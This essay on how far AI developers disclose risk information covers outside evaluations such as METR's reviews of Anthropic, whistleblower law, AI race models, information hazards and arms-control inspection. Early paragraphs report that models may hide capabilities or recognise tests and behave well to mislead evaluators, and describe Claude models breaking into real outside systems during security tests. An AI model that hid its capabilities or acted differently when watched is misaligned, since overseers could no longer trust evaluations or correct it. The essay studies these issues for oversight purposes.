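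The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review partly corrects the overly reassuring impression left by the public report, since readers now know that the withheld examples count against the monitoring. They still can't tell how much, or whether they would draw the same conclusion from the examples themselves.

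Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. It did not, and it made no redactions, although METR made minor changes in response to its comments. But a company could use a veto without admitting it, and published reviews may then resemble the antidepressant trials in medical journals, with an unknown number of bad results missing. Listing each evaluation publicly before it begins would work here, as it did for the trials.

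An evaluator can't reveal what the company doesn't know. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that the models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes, might change suddenly in their capabilities and tendencies with scale, and may notice more often than it thinks that they are being tested. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test will mislead both the evaluator and the developer.

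Developers don't know everything their models have done. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case, from January, which the search had missed. Staff found the overlooked transcripts in August while gathering material to share with METR, so the outside review helped before the reviewers had read anything. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe.

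METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In February, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim. In May, METR (2026) published its original review together with an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the update anticipated.

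The same subject led to heavier redactions in November, when METR had far more access. Over about 11 weeks, it studied internal data and interviewed employees, and it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public text omits some of the findings that most shaped METR's view of the risk.

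ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote "We redacted a lot" and accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. McCandlish argued that explaining the speedup would be commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible and favour the same decision, so an outsider can't tell which mattered more.

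The terms of METR's work in the second half of 2026 varied a good deal:

| Work | What METR could see | What the company could remove | Could METR disclose that there were cuts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot on OpenAI's monitoring, July–August | Code, documents and some staff, under escort | Sensitive information, from what was already only a summary | No |
| Hugging Face review, August | About 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board | Any non-public information | Yes |
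| Anthropic's misalignment section, October | The internal risk report | Anything, including the whole review | It stated that there were none |
| Anthropic's R&D section, November | The internal risk report and extensive other data | Any non-public information | Yes |
| Embedded team at Anthropic, from October | Roughly what the company's risk staff see | Narrow categories set in advance | Yes, and it can object to them |

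The right in the last column does a company very little harm, since it reveals no secrets. It helps readers a lot, because without it they would either assume the evaluators had overlooked the missing evidence or not notice that any was missing.

### The White House accord

So far companies have offered these terms voluntarily. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", which suggests it is not legally binding.

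The White House announced on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies will therefore have to choose their auditors up to a month before they know the standards the auditors might check them against.

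The accord does not specify how the reviews should work, so each company will presumably negotiate what its auditors may see, what they may publish and what happens if it ignores their advice. A company could probably meet the December deadline by hiring a firm on the terms of OpenAI's summer pilot, and the public would learn little. In September, evaluators had proposed minimum conditions in a public letter, which more than 200 researchers have signed. The conditions were independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. METR added proposals in October, including private interviews with staff and prompt publication. The January standards would be an obvious place for such conditions, though they may cover only what companies do internally.

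### Disclosure to the government

A government can test a model too, and it has powers that METR lacks. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at first, at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

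Giving officials early access to a model makes its developer more transparent to them but may do nothing for anyone else. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information on its AI testing framework. There are good reasons to keep some test results secret, particularly on weapons, but it is much harder to see why the public can't know which models the government tests, for what dangers, and who decides what to do about a bad result. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether officials held back a model because it was dangerous or for some other reason, or whether they treat all companies alike. By contrast, when Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview, it published the model's scores and the main weaknesses of the tests.

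### Employees and the right to warn

Employees already have inside access, and they know things that an outside evaluator's contract wouldn't cover. On June 4, 2024, current and former workers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published an open letter, some of them anonymously. They wrote that AI companies have a lot of non-public information about the risks of their systems but only weak obligations to share it with governments, according to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*. Broad confidentiality agreements kept employees from raising concerns with anyone but the company that might be at fault.

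Such agreements can be expensive to break. That May, Vox had reported that people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it dropped the terms.

The signatories also explained why ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them much. These laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many dangerous practices in AI are legal. Suppose an engineer discovers that a model can give expert help with a biological weapon, and the company decides to release it anyway. If no law forbids the release, the company may be able to fire or sue the engineer for speaking out. An employee who reported falsified accounts would be much better protected.

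The letter asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to support open criticism. It also asked them to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and not to punish people who go public after other channels have failed. It accepted that employees should use the anonymous process first once it existed. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee, and that unauthorised disclosures could help malicious actors. But a hotline run by the company is of limited use to someone whose complaint is about its leaders.

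California's SB 53 closed part of the gap in January 2026. The law bars frontier developers from preventing or punishing reports by employees who have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The activities don't have to be illegal. Employees can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

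SB 53's protection, however, applies only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers the same danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of legal violations. SB 53 also does not protect disclosures to journalists. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. As introduced, it covered reports of substantial and specific dangers to public safety, public health or national security, whether or not the company had broken a law.

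Many employee concerns would still not qualify for protection under SB 53. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in 2026 and publicly argued that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". His main complaint, quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, was about culture. A weak safety culture is rarely a specific danger that could kill more than 50 people, so the law would probably not have protected a report about it. But it is useful to know that the person responsible for the safety reports thought this, and readers could not have learned it from the reports themselves.

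Outsiders can infer from a resignation that something may be wrong, but it gives them little they can check. People who leave in protest may also be unrepresentative of their colleagues, though the employees who spoke anonymously to Axios in November had similar fears. Documents would be stronger evidence, as were the notes and tissue samples that Faina Abramova hid from the KGB in Sverdlovsk, but confidentiality agreements protect documents most strictly. An employee who can't safely publish a document could still tell an embedded evaluator where to look for it, if the two can talk in private.

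## When disclosure itself raises the danger

Anthropic may have had commercial motives for redacting METR's November review, but its worry about speeding up other developers could still be right. Some true information makes an accident or an attack more likely if it reaches the wrong people or comes out too early. People may also make worse decisions when they know others are watching.

### Why a close rival makes a leader careless

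*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of information in a technology race. It was written with AI in mind, but it applies to any race in which coming first is a great advantage and precautions take time.

Each of *n* teams has a capability, *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *µ*. Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the technology. The technology causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

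A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins.

The larger *µ* is, the more capability matters compared with cutting corners. A team that drops every precaution gains one point, which is small if *µ* is 10, because capabilities can then differ by up to ten points, but outweighs any possible difference in capability if *µ* is 0.5.

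Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.5, its only rival has 1.3, both know this, and *e* is 1. If the leader takes every precaution, it scores 0.5, and the rival can beat it with a safety level just under 0.8. The leader expects this and cuts its own safety, which gives the rival a reason to cut further. The cutting ends when the leader's safety level reaches 0.2. The leader then scores 1.3, which the rival could match only by taking no precautions, and that would mean certain disaster. So the leader wins, with an 80% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

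Less enmity helps because the rival then also benefits if the leader wins safely. If *e* is 0.5, the same leader can keep its safety level at 0.4. The rival could still win by cutting its own safety level to just below 0.2, but it would rather let the leader win, which is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to it.

Teams may know less than this. The table gives the winner's safety level, which is never above 1, and the risk of disaster for two teams.

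| What the teams know | Winner's safety level | Risk if *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2 | Risk if *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | *µ* / *en* | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | *c* / (*en* − *e* + 1) | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | lead / *e* | 42% | 67% |

In the middle row, a strong team is more careful than a weak one, because it will probably win anyway. With *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, the stronger of two teams has a capability of 4/3 on average, so its safety level averages 2/3 and the risk is 1/3. The general formula, for *µ* up to *en* − *e* + 1, is:

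risk = 1 − *nµ* / ((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1))

When both competitors' capabilities are public, even a strong leader takes risks if its rival is close. With the same values, the lead is too small for complete safety in three out of four races.

The last two rows switch order in the right-hand column. There, a team that knows only its own capability never has a safety level above a third, because even when it is far ahead, it can't tell. Public knowledge lets a team with a clear lead choose a higher safety level.

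The finding that complete ignorance is safest has little practical use. Armstrong and colleagues argue that such ignorance was realistic in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to develop. Developers now test their models constantly, so the practical choice is whether to share what they know.

That choice may also matter less than how hostile the teams are and how many are racing. Two teams that published their capabilities and halved their enmity would face a 23% risk (*µ* = 2, *e* = 0.5), compared with 33% for two that stayed secretive and hostile. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make trust harder to build. With five hostile teams instead of two, the risk is about 67% whether capabilities are public or private.

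### What luck changes

In this model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider that unrealistic for a new technology, where a weaker team may happen on the right idea first. Their version has two states, and luck enters through a logistic success function. If the states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability:

exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂))

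The parameter *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. At *m* = 0, chance alone decides the race, and as *m* grows, the result approaches that of the original model.

Luck makes cutting corners less tempting for close rivals. In the original model, a team tied with its rival can guarantee a win by lowering its safety level by 0.1. With *m* = 2, the same cut raises its chance of winning only from 50% to 55%. Two states that know they are equally capable, with *e* = 1, would take no risk at *m* = 2. The risk is 67% at *m* = 6 and 90% at *m* = 20.

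Luck has less effect on how much risk states take when they know only their own capability. Such a state typically expects a sizeable gap between itself and its rival, so it goes on taking risks because a slightly larger role for luck hardly changes its chances. Public knowledge is therefore safer than private knowledge except when small leads decide the race. In one simulation, with *µ* = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9, public knowledge became more dangerous once *m* passed about 6, the point at which a state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 77% of the time.

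Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. If the loser can cause a disaster too, each state benefits less from its own caution, and the risk rises whatever the states know. This seems closer to AI, where several companies run powerful models at once. But public knowledge becomes the safer option because of luck, not because the loser can also cause a disaster.

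Their historical example of the harm from private knowledge is the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds by 1959. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The mistake resembles the American fear of a German atomic bomb. But the United States had over 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it knew it was ahead. The example is also about the number of weapons, while the model is about precautions.

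They cite the Soviet satellite Sputnik as an example of the danger of public knowledge between close rivals. Its launch in October 1957 led President Eisenhower to speed up an American programme he had not treated as urgent, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later.

It is hard to say which of these situations AI development resembles, because nobody has a good estimate of *m*. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect small leads to matter less in a technology's early, uncertain stages. But small leads could matter a lot if AI systems take over most AI research, since a company slightly ahead might then pull away quickly. In a plain-language summary of the work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

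### Keeping a promise to slow down

In both models the teams choose once, whereas real companies can respond to what the others do. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said they favoured slowing down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would keep to a slower pace without a government forcing them to.

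In one model of two competing firms, safety research advances at a fixed speed, and a disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm moves ahead of that research. More capability brings a firm more profit, but a disaster ends both firms' profits. Each firm can therefore gain from moving no faster than safety research if it expects its rival to do the same and to respond to any cheating by racing.

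Hidden internal models weaken that threat. Suppose that firms keeping pace with safety research work at half their top speed, and that a model stays secret for six months before deployment. A firm that secretly works at top speed will be ahead by three months of full-speed work when its rival finds out. The firms will race if the danger is low and hold back if it is high enough, regardless of how quickly they learn about each other. Between those levels, restraint can last only if the delay is shorter than some limit, so prompt disclosure of internal capabilities makes the agreement easier to keep.

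However, better information does not always help. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, consider two firms that can stop racing for good, but each learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay. If news travels very slowly, both may race until disaster, because the first to stop would lose profits while the danger continued. Each firm may also suspect that the other is reckless enough never to stop. When trust is moderate, somewhat faster news can make matters worse, because each firm loses little by waiting for confirmation that the other has stopped, so neither stops first. If news travels faster still, this problem goes away, because a firm that stops can count on its rival to notice and follow almost at once.

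A firm in these models mainly needs to know whether its rival is still racing. A developer could disclose that it had paused a training run, or stayed below an agreed limit, without revealing how its AI systems work.

People may also copy the risks they see others take. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants race in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. The unsafe move earned the player more right away but raised their risk of a setback if they won or tied.

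The experiment supported neither of the hypotheses registered in advance, which concerned the size of the risk and the players' attitudes to risk. In a later exploratory analysis, players whose opponent had just moved unsafely had nearly twice the odds of doing so themselves. Players who fell behind also made more unsafe choices. Every pair had the same information about each other, so the experiment can't show whether secrecy would have made them safer. But it does suggest that news of a rival's carelessness might make others more careless, and that news of a rival's caution might make them more careful.

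### Which kinds of openness tighten a race

Publishing a method shows a rival how far ahead you are and helps them catch up. Bostrom thinks openness about code and science would probably narrow the gap between developers in the final stage of an AI race, because developers with the same algorithms would differ mainly in data and computing power.

Suppose the leading developer needs six more months to make a finished system safe. It can take that time if it has a year's lead, but if several others are only weeks behind, one of them may release a dangerous system before the leader finishes. A close race also makes it hard to use safety measures that lower performance, such as one that makes the system run a hundred times slower. The more developers are near the front, the more likely at least one will go ahead without adequate precautions.

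Bostrom considers openness about safety techniques clearly good, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. Outsiders may be especially useful for safety work, because a developer can fool itself about safety more easily than about performance, which it can measure every day. Openness about goals and governance also looks good, since rivals who expect to share in the benefits have less reason to rush, which would reduce *e* in the race model. Openness about capabilities has mixed effects. It helps governments and the public prepare, but it may show rivals that they are close enough to win.

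The danger of disclosure also depends on timing. Publishing a scientific method long before the technology becomes dangerous adds little danger, because the method would have spread by then anyway. A developer could therefore start out open and become secretive later. But if everyone knows it can do this, they can't take its early openness as a promise to share the eventual benefits, and that promise was one of the main attractions of openness.

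Bostrom's argument was strongest where publication would give rivals something they lacked, such as the details of a new training method. Rivals can already use a model that is on sale, so they would learn little more from a summary of its dangers.

### Knowledge that helps people do harm

Some information is dangerous even if nobody is racing. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) uses the term for risks that arise when true information spreads and either causes harm directly or enables someone to cause it. Specific data, such as a weapon blueprint, is the obvious example, but a skilled person may need only a general idea. The first nuclear explosion showed every government that a bomb was possible, which was valuable to know even without a design.

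Drawing attention to published information can also be risky. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, and public debate about the most frightening one narrows the search. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires in a similar way, because an adversary who notices it will infer that the secret is worth having. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by a former British intelligence officer, became a bestseller when Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

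The best-known dispute over hazardous research concerned H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between humans. In 2011 Ron Fouchier, at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, separately submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. They had changed the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people.

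US officials sought advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). The board had no legal power over the journals (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). In December 2011 it voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. It recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the details someone would need to repeat the work.

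Fouchier wanted the details published so that countries with H5N1 outbreaks could watch for the same changes in the wild and act quickly. According to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, he also argued that terrorists had much easier options. But publicity had made it hard to play down the danger. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* reports that Fouchier himself had called the result "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

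In January 2012 the lead researchers and 37 colleagues agreed to pause this kind of work for 60 days, and the pause eventually lasted a year. The board met again in March, after the researchers had revised their papers and presented more data. This time it voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper. It also voted 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications to the paper.

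NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the revised papers would not help anyone do harm in the near term, because the altered viruses did not seem to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. It also thought the findings might help health officials track the virus, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation. The majority still wanted Fouchier to leave out any further information that would make a virus with both traits possible.

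The minority concluded that the same manuscript was immediately useful to someone with bad intentions. They also doubted the benefits, because the virus might evolve differently in nature and existing surveillance could not detect a dangerous strain in time to stop it. The US health secretary accepted the board's advice on April 20, according to NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*.

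Eighteen experts with full access to the papers could not agree on whether the text was dangerous, so a company or a regulator deciding alone about a similar result could easily get it wrong. The board also lacked good options. Its chair had said that the redactions were not meant to keep details from people with a legitimate need to know, but there was no workable way to send the details only to those people. Both the majority and the minority said that such a system was critically needed. With one, a laboratory in a country with H5N1 outbreaks could have received the full data while the journals published a shorter version.

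By the time a manuscript reaches a journal, the experiment is over and several people know the result. US policy therefore moved towards reviewing potentially dangerous research before funding it. Under a framework from 2013, the health department would fund certain H5N1 experiments only if they met seven conditions, one of which was that the researchers expected to share the results widely. It is better to decide whether a result would be too dangerous to share before anyone produces it. Epstein notes that even the broader policy of May 2024 covered only government-funded research, so a private laboratory could avoid the review.

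### Flaws that nobody has fixed yet

Software security has a more settled way of handling dangerous information. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maintainers first and publishes the details only after they have fixed it or a deadline has passed, often 90 days. The delay gives the maintainers time to protect users before publication helps attackers use the flaw. Eventual publication gives the maintainers more reason to hurry and lets users know that they need an update.

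Delaying disclosure of a software flaw makes sense because the flaw loses most of its value to attackers once users have installed the fix. Nuclear weapons have no similar fix, so waiting 90 days to publish a design would achieve nothing.

AI is straining this system. Researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

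Many other maintainers can't work at that speed. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI models have found. VulnCheck counted 217 listed as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), so only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix. Some of the reports were presumably recent, and some fixes may be missing from the ledger.

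If a fixed disclosure deadline applied to all of these flaws, attackers could get thousands of descriptions of exploitable weaknesses. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, a share that has barely changed, but that would still be about 1,400 out of 100,000. A longer deadline is also risky, because other people may use AI models to find the same flaws in the meantime. It would make sense to publish sooner where a fix exists or attackers already know about the flaw, and to send more help to maintainers who are falling behind.

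A ledger like Anthropic's makes delayed disclosure less of a problem because it shows how many flaws the company has found and how many remain open, without revealing how to exploit them. A finder can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of a confidential report. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the flaw, but once the report comes out, anyone can use it to check that the finder had written the report by the date the fingerprint was published and has not changed it since.

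### Deciding in front of an audience

Disclosure can also do harm even when the information itself is harmless, because people change their behaviour when they know that others will see it. The economist Andrea Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, models an expert who wants to look competent. In the model, showing the expert's employer how a decision turned out is helpful, but showing the employer the decision itself can lead the expert to ignore useful evidence and do whatever a competent person would usually do.

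Suppose 30% of a company's new models are dangerous. Half of its safety reviewers are able and always judge correctly, while the rest are right 60% of the time. The reviewers don't know which group they are in, and they want the company's board to think they are able.

If everyone is honest, able reviewers will raise the alarm on 30% of the models and weaker ones on 46%. A board that sees only the verdicts will put the chance that a reviewer is able at 39% after an alarm and 56% after an all-clear. A reviewer who sees warning signs can therefore protect their reputation by keeping quiet.

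Now suppose the board will also learn whether the model was dangerous. A reviewer who sees warning signs can still expect a rating of 39% on average for raising the alarm, but only 23% for keeping quiet, because the model is probably dangerous and the board would then discover the mistake. Honesty is now the better choice, so Prat's model gives a reason to publish decisions after their consequences are known.

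The US Federal Reserve's Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, had long recorded its meetings to help staff write the minutes. Most members believed that the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, acknowledged that transcripts existed, and the committee soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. This gave economists an unusual chance to compare what members said when they thought their words were private with what they said once they knew they were not.

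Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used software to identify the topics members discussed in each meeting. They compared newer members with experienced ones because interest rates and the economy also changed over those years, which would make a simple before-and-after comparison unreliable. Newer members have more of a reputation to build, so publication should affect them more, while a change in the economy should affect both groups.

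After the change, newer members came better prepared. When the committee discussed the state of the economy, they covered more topics and referred to more figures. But when it debated what to do, they joined in less and kept closer to Greenspan's topics. An earlier study of the same transcripts, *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008), found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with Greenspan's proposals.

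Hansen and colleagues also measured how much each member's choice of topics influenced what others discussed later. Newer members became more influential, which suggests that better preparation outweighed the loss of open debate. This is reasonable evidence that publication improved the discussion on balance, but it doesn't show that the committee set better interest rates.

The effect could be worse at an AI company deciding whether to release a model. A safety researcher who objects may be contradicting a chief executive with billions of dollars at stake, and a published objection could become evidence in a lawsuit. If the minutes were published immediately, the real argument might move to private conversations. But if they stayed completely secret, nobody outside could tell whether the company had ignored a warning. An embedded evaluator could read the minutes immediately and interview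 the objectors in private, and the public could read the minutes later. A five-year delay is probably too long when models become obsolete within months, but a year might be enough.

### What to hold back, and from whom

A developer might find that its unreleased model is extremely good at breaking into computers. The developer can give the test results to a regulator and an outside evaluator the same day. The maintainers of vulnerable software need the details of each flaw first, and the public can have them once there is a fix. If the developer has agreed with its rivals to slow down, the rivals need to know quickly whether it is keeping its word, but they don't need the training method. The developer can wait to publish the record of who argued for and against release until the effects of the decision are visible.

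The public could still learn early on that the model exists, roughly what it can do, and what safeguards the developer has. In the race models, a developer has some reason to hide even this much from a close rival, but only if small leads are decisive and the rival couldn't find out anyway. The developer in these models has no reason to hide it from a regulator that can keep a secret.

Restricting information to certain people works only if they don't pass it on. A company can sue an evaluator that leaks its secrets, but a state can do little if a foreign inspector takes its secrets home.

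## Why rival states refuse inspection

In February 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union said it might allow two or three. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send people to look at suspicious sites. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev often said that more than three visits a year would amount to spying.

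The gap had once been much wider. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew an earlier offer of three inspections, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies", according to Time's *world test ban chronology*. Kennedy (1963) reminded Khrushchev in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that the Americans had previously insisted on 12 to 20. Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had since offered two to four, but Dean, whose meetings with the Soviets had no interpreter, said the figure was eight to ten.

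President Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable precautions against inspectors spying on their way to a site. By April the United States and Britain were proposing about 30 inspections over seven years, according to unnamed sources in Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a news report from the time. In July Khrushchev ruled out all inspections. The treaty that the three countries signed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

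A seemingly small issue, a few visits a year, prevented an agreement that both governments said they wanted. Many other arms talks have failed in a similar way. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) offers a general explanation, which it calls the transparency–security trade-off. Access that proves a state's compliance may also expose its weaknesses to a rival.

### How much monitoring is enough, and how much is safe

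If two rivals agreed now to the settlement that an arms race would eventually lead to, both could save the money they would have spent on weapons. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman consider this incomplete, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let the other side inspect it.

In their model, an inspecting state and a state that might arm are dividing something they both want, such as territory or influence. In each period the inspecting state either proposes a division or takes some costly action, which could be an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The other state decides whether to admit inspectors and accept the proposal, and then whether to work secretly on new weapons. Under a deal, it promises not to arm in return for better terms, which end if the inspecting state catches it cheating.

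The state will keep its promise if it expects to lose at least as much by cheating as it gains:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

- δ is the weight the states give to the next period compared with this one, between 0 and 1.
- λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapons.
- τ is the chance that the inspecting state detects work that has not yet succeeded.
- S is what the deal saves the two states together, and so the most that the inspecting state can offer as a reward.
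- k is the cost of one period of secret work.
- G is the gain from arming: how much better off the cheater would be with the weapons than if it were caught and punished.

The left side is the reward that a cheater can expect to lose. The cheater loses it if the work succeeds, because the new weapons then become known, or if the work fails and the rival state notices.

Suppose δ is 0.9, λ is 0.1, k is 0.05 and S is 1. If the gain from arming is 4, the right side is 0.31, and the chance of detection must be at least 27% per period. If the gain is 8, the chance of detection must be at least 72%. In neither case does detection have to be close to certain. With 27% detection, a state that cheated in every period would get its weapons before anyone noticed about 29% of the time, but the likely loss would still be enough to deter it.

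Inspectors may also learn things that would help their own government in a war, such as where the other side's defences are thin. If they learn enough, their government may prefer attacking or arming to keeping the deal. To rule this out, a second condition has to hold:

δW(τ) + R ≤ δ / (1 − δ)

W(τ) is what the inspecting state can expect from a conflict, given what its inspectors have learned. R is what the other state can expect from expelling the inspectors and then arming. The right side is the total value the two states have to divide from the next period on, which is 9 in this example. If R is 1.2 and W is above about 8.7, no division would satisfy both states.

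A deal is possible only if there is enough monitoring to deter cheating but not so much that it dangerously helps an enemy. If a state can't safely allow more than a 40% chance of detection, it can make a deal when the gain from arming is 4, but not when the gain is 8, because a larger gain takes a higher chance of detection to deter.

If inspections revealed only whether a state was arming, there would be no limit on how much inspection it could safely accept. Coe and Vaynman prove that the two states could then always make a deal without perfect monitoring, however tempting the weapons were. So distrust alone does not prevent agreement in their model. With good enough monitoring, the inspecting state would see a violation almost at once and could respond as it would have without a deal.

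That proof assumes that each period is short, so that a cheater can't get far between checks. In the example, even certain detection would not deter a state that stood to gain more than about 10.6. Checking twice as often would roughly double that limit. The assumption is reasonable for a battleship, which takes years to build, but less so for anything a state could finish in a few days.

How quickly inspections become unsafe for a state depends partly on what else inspectors could see at the site. A ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs mostly requires visits to a few large reactors and enrichment plants. A ban on turning that material into bombs could require visits to many military bases, because the work is small in scale and easy to pass off as ordinary explosives testing. Coe and Vaynman think this explains why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed extensive monitoring of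 reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of military bases.

Sometimes a state's own spies and satellites provide enough information. Then nobody has to let anyone in, and the trade-off doesn't arise.

### Iraq's palaces

Coe and Vaynman test their theory on three arms races that together account for almost 40% of world military spending over the past two centuries. Iraq accounts for little of that spending but is the most striking case. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors were supposed to confirm that Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, and in 2003 the United States invaded to remove weapons that Iraq no longer had.

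The Americans couldn't rely on their own intelligence. Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme before the war. Afterwards it hid most of its biological programme, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected because of a family quarrel.

Saddam Hussein had good reason to keep inspectors out of certain places, since the United States was helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The presidential palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites like these, and in captured recordings Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.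 This account comes from Coe and Vaynman, who draw on the work of Gregory Koblentz, a scholar of biological and chemical weapons.

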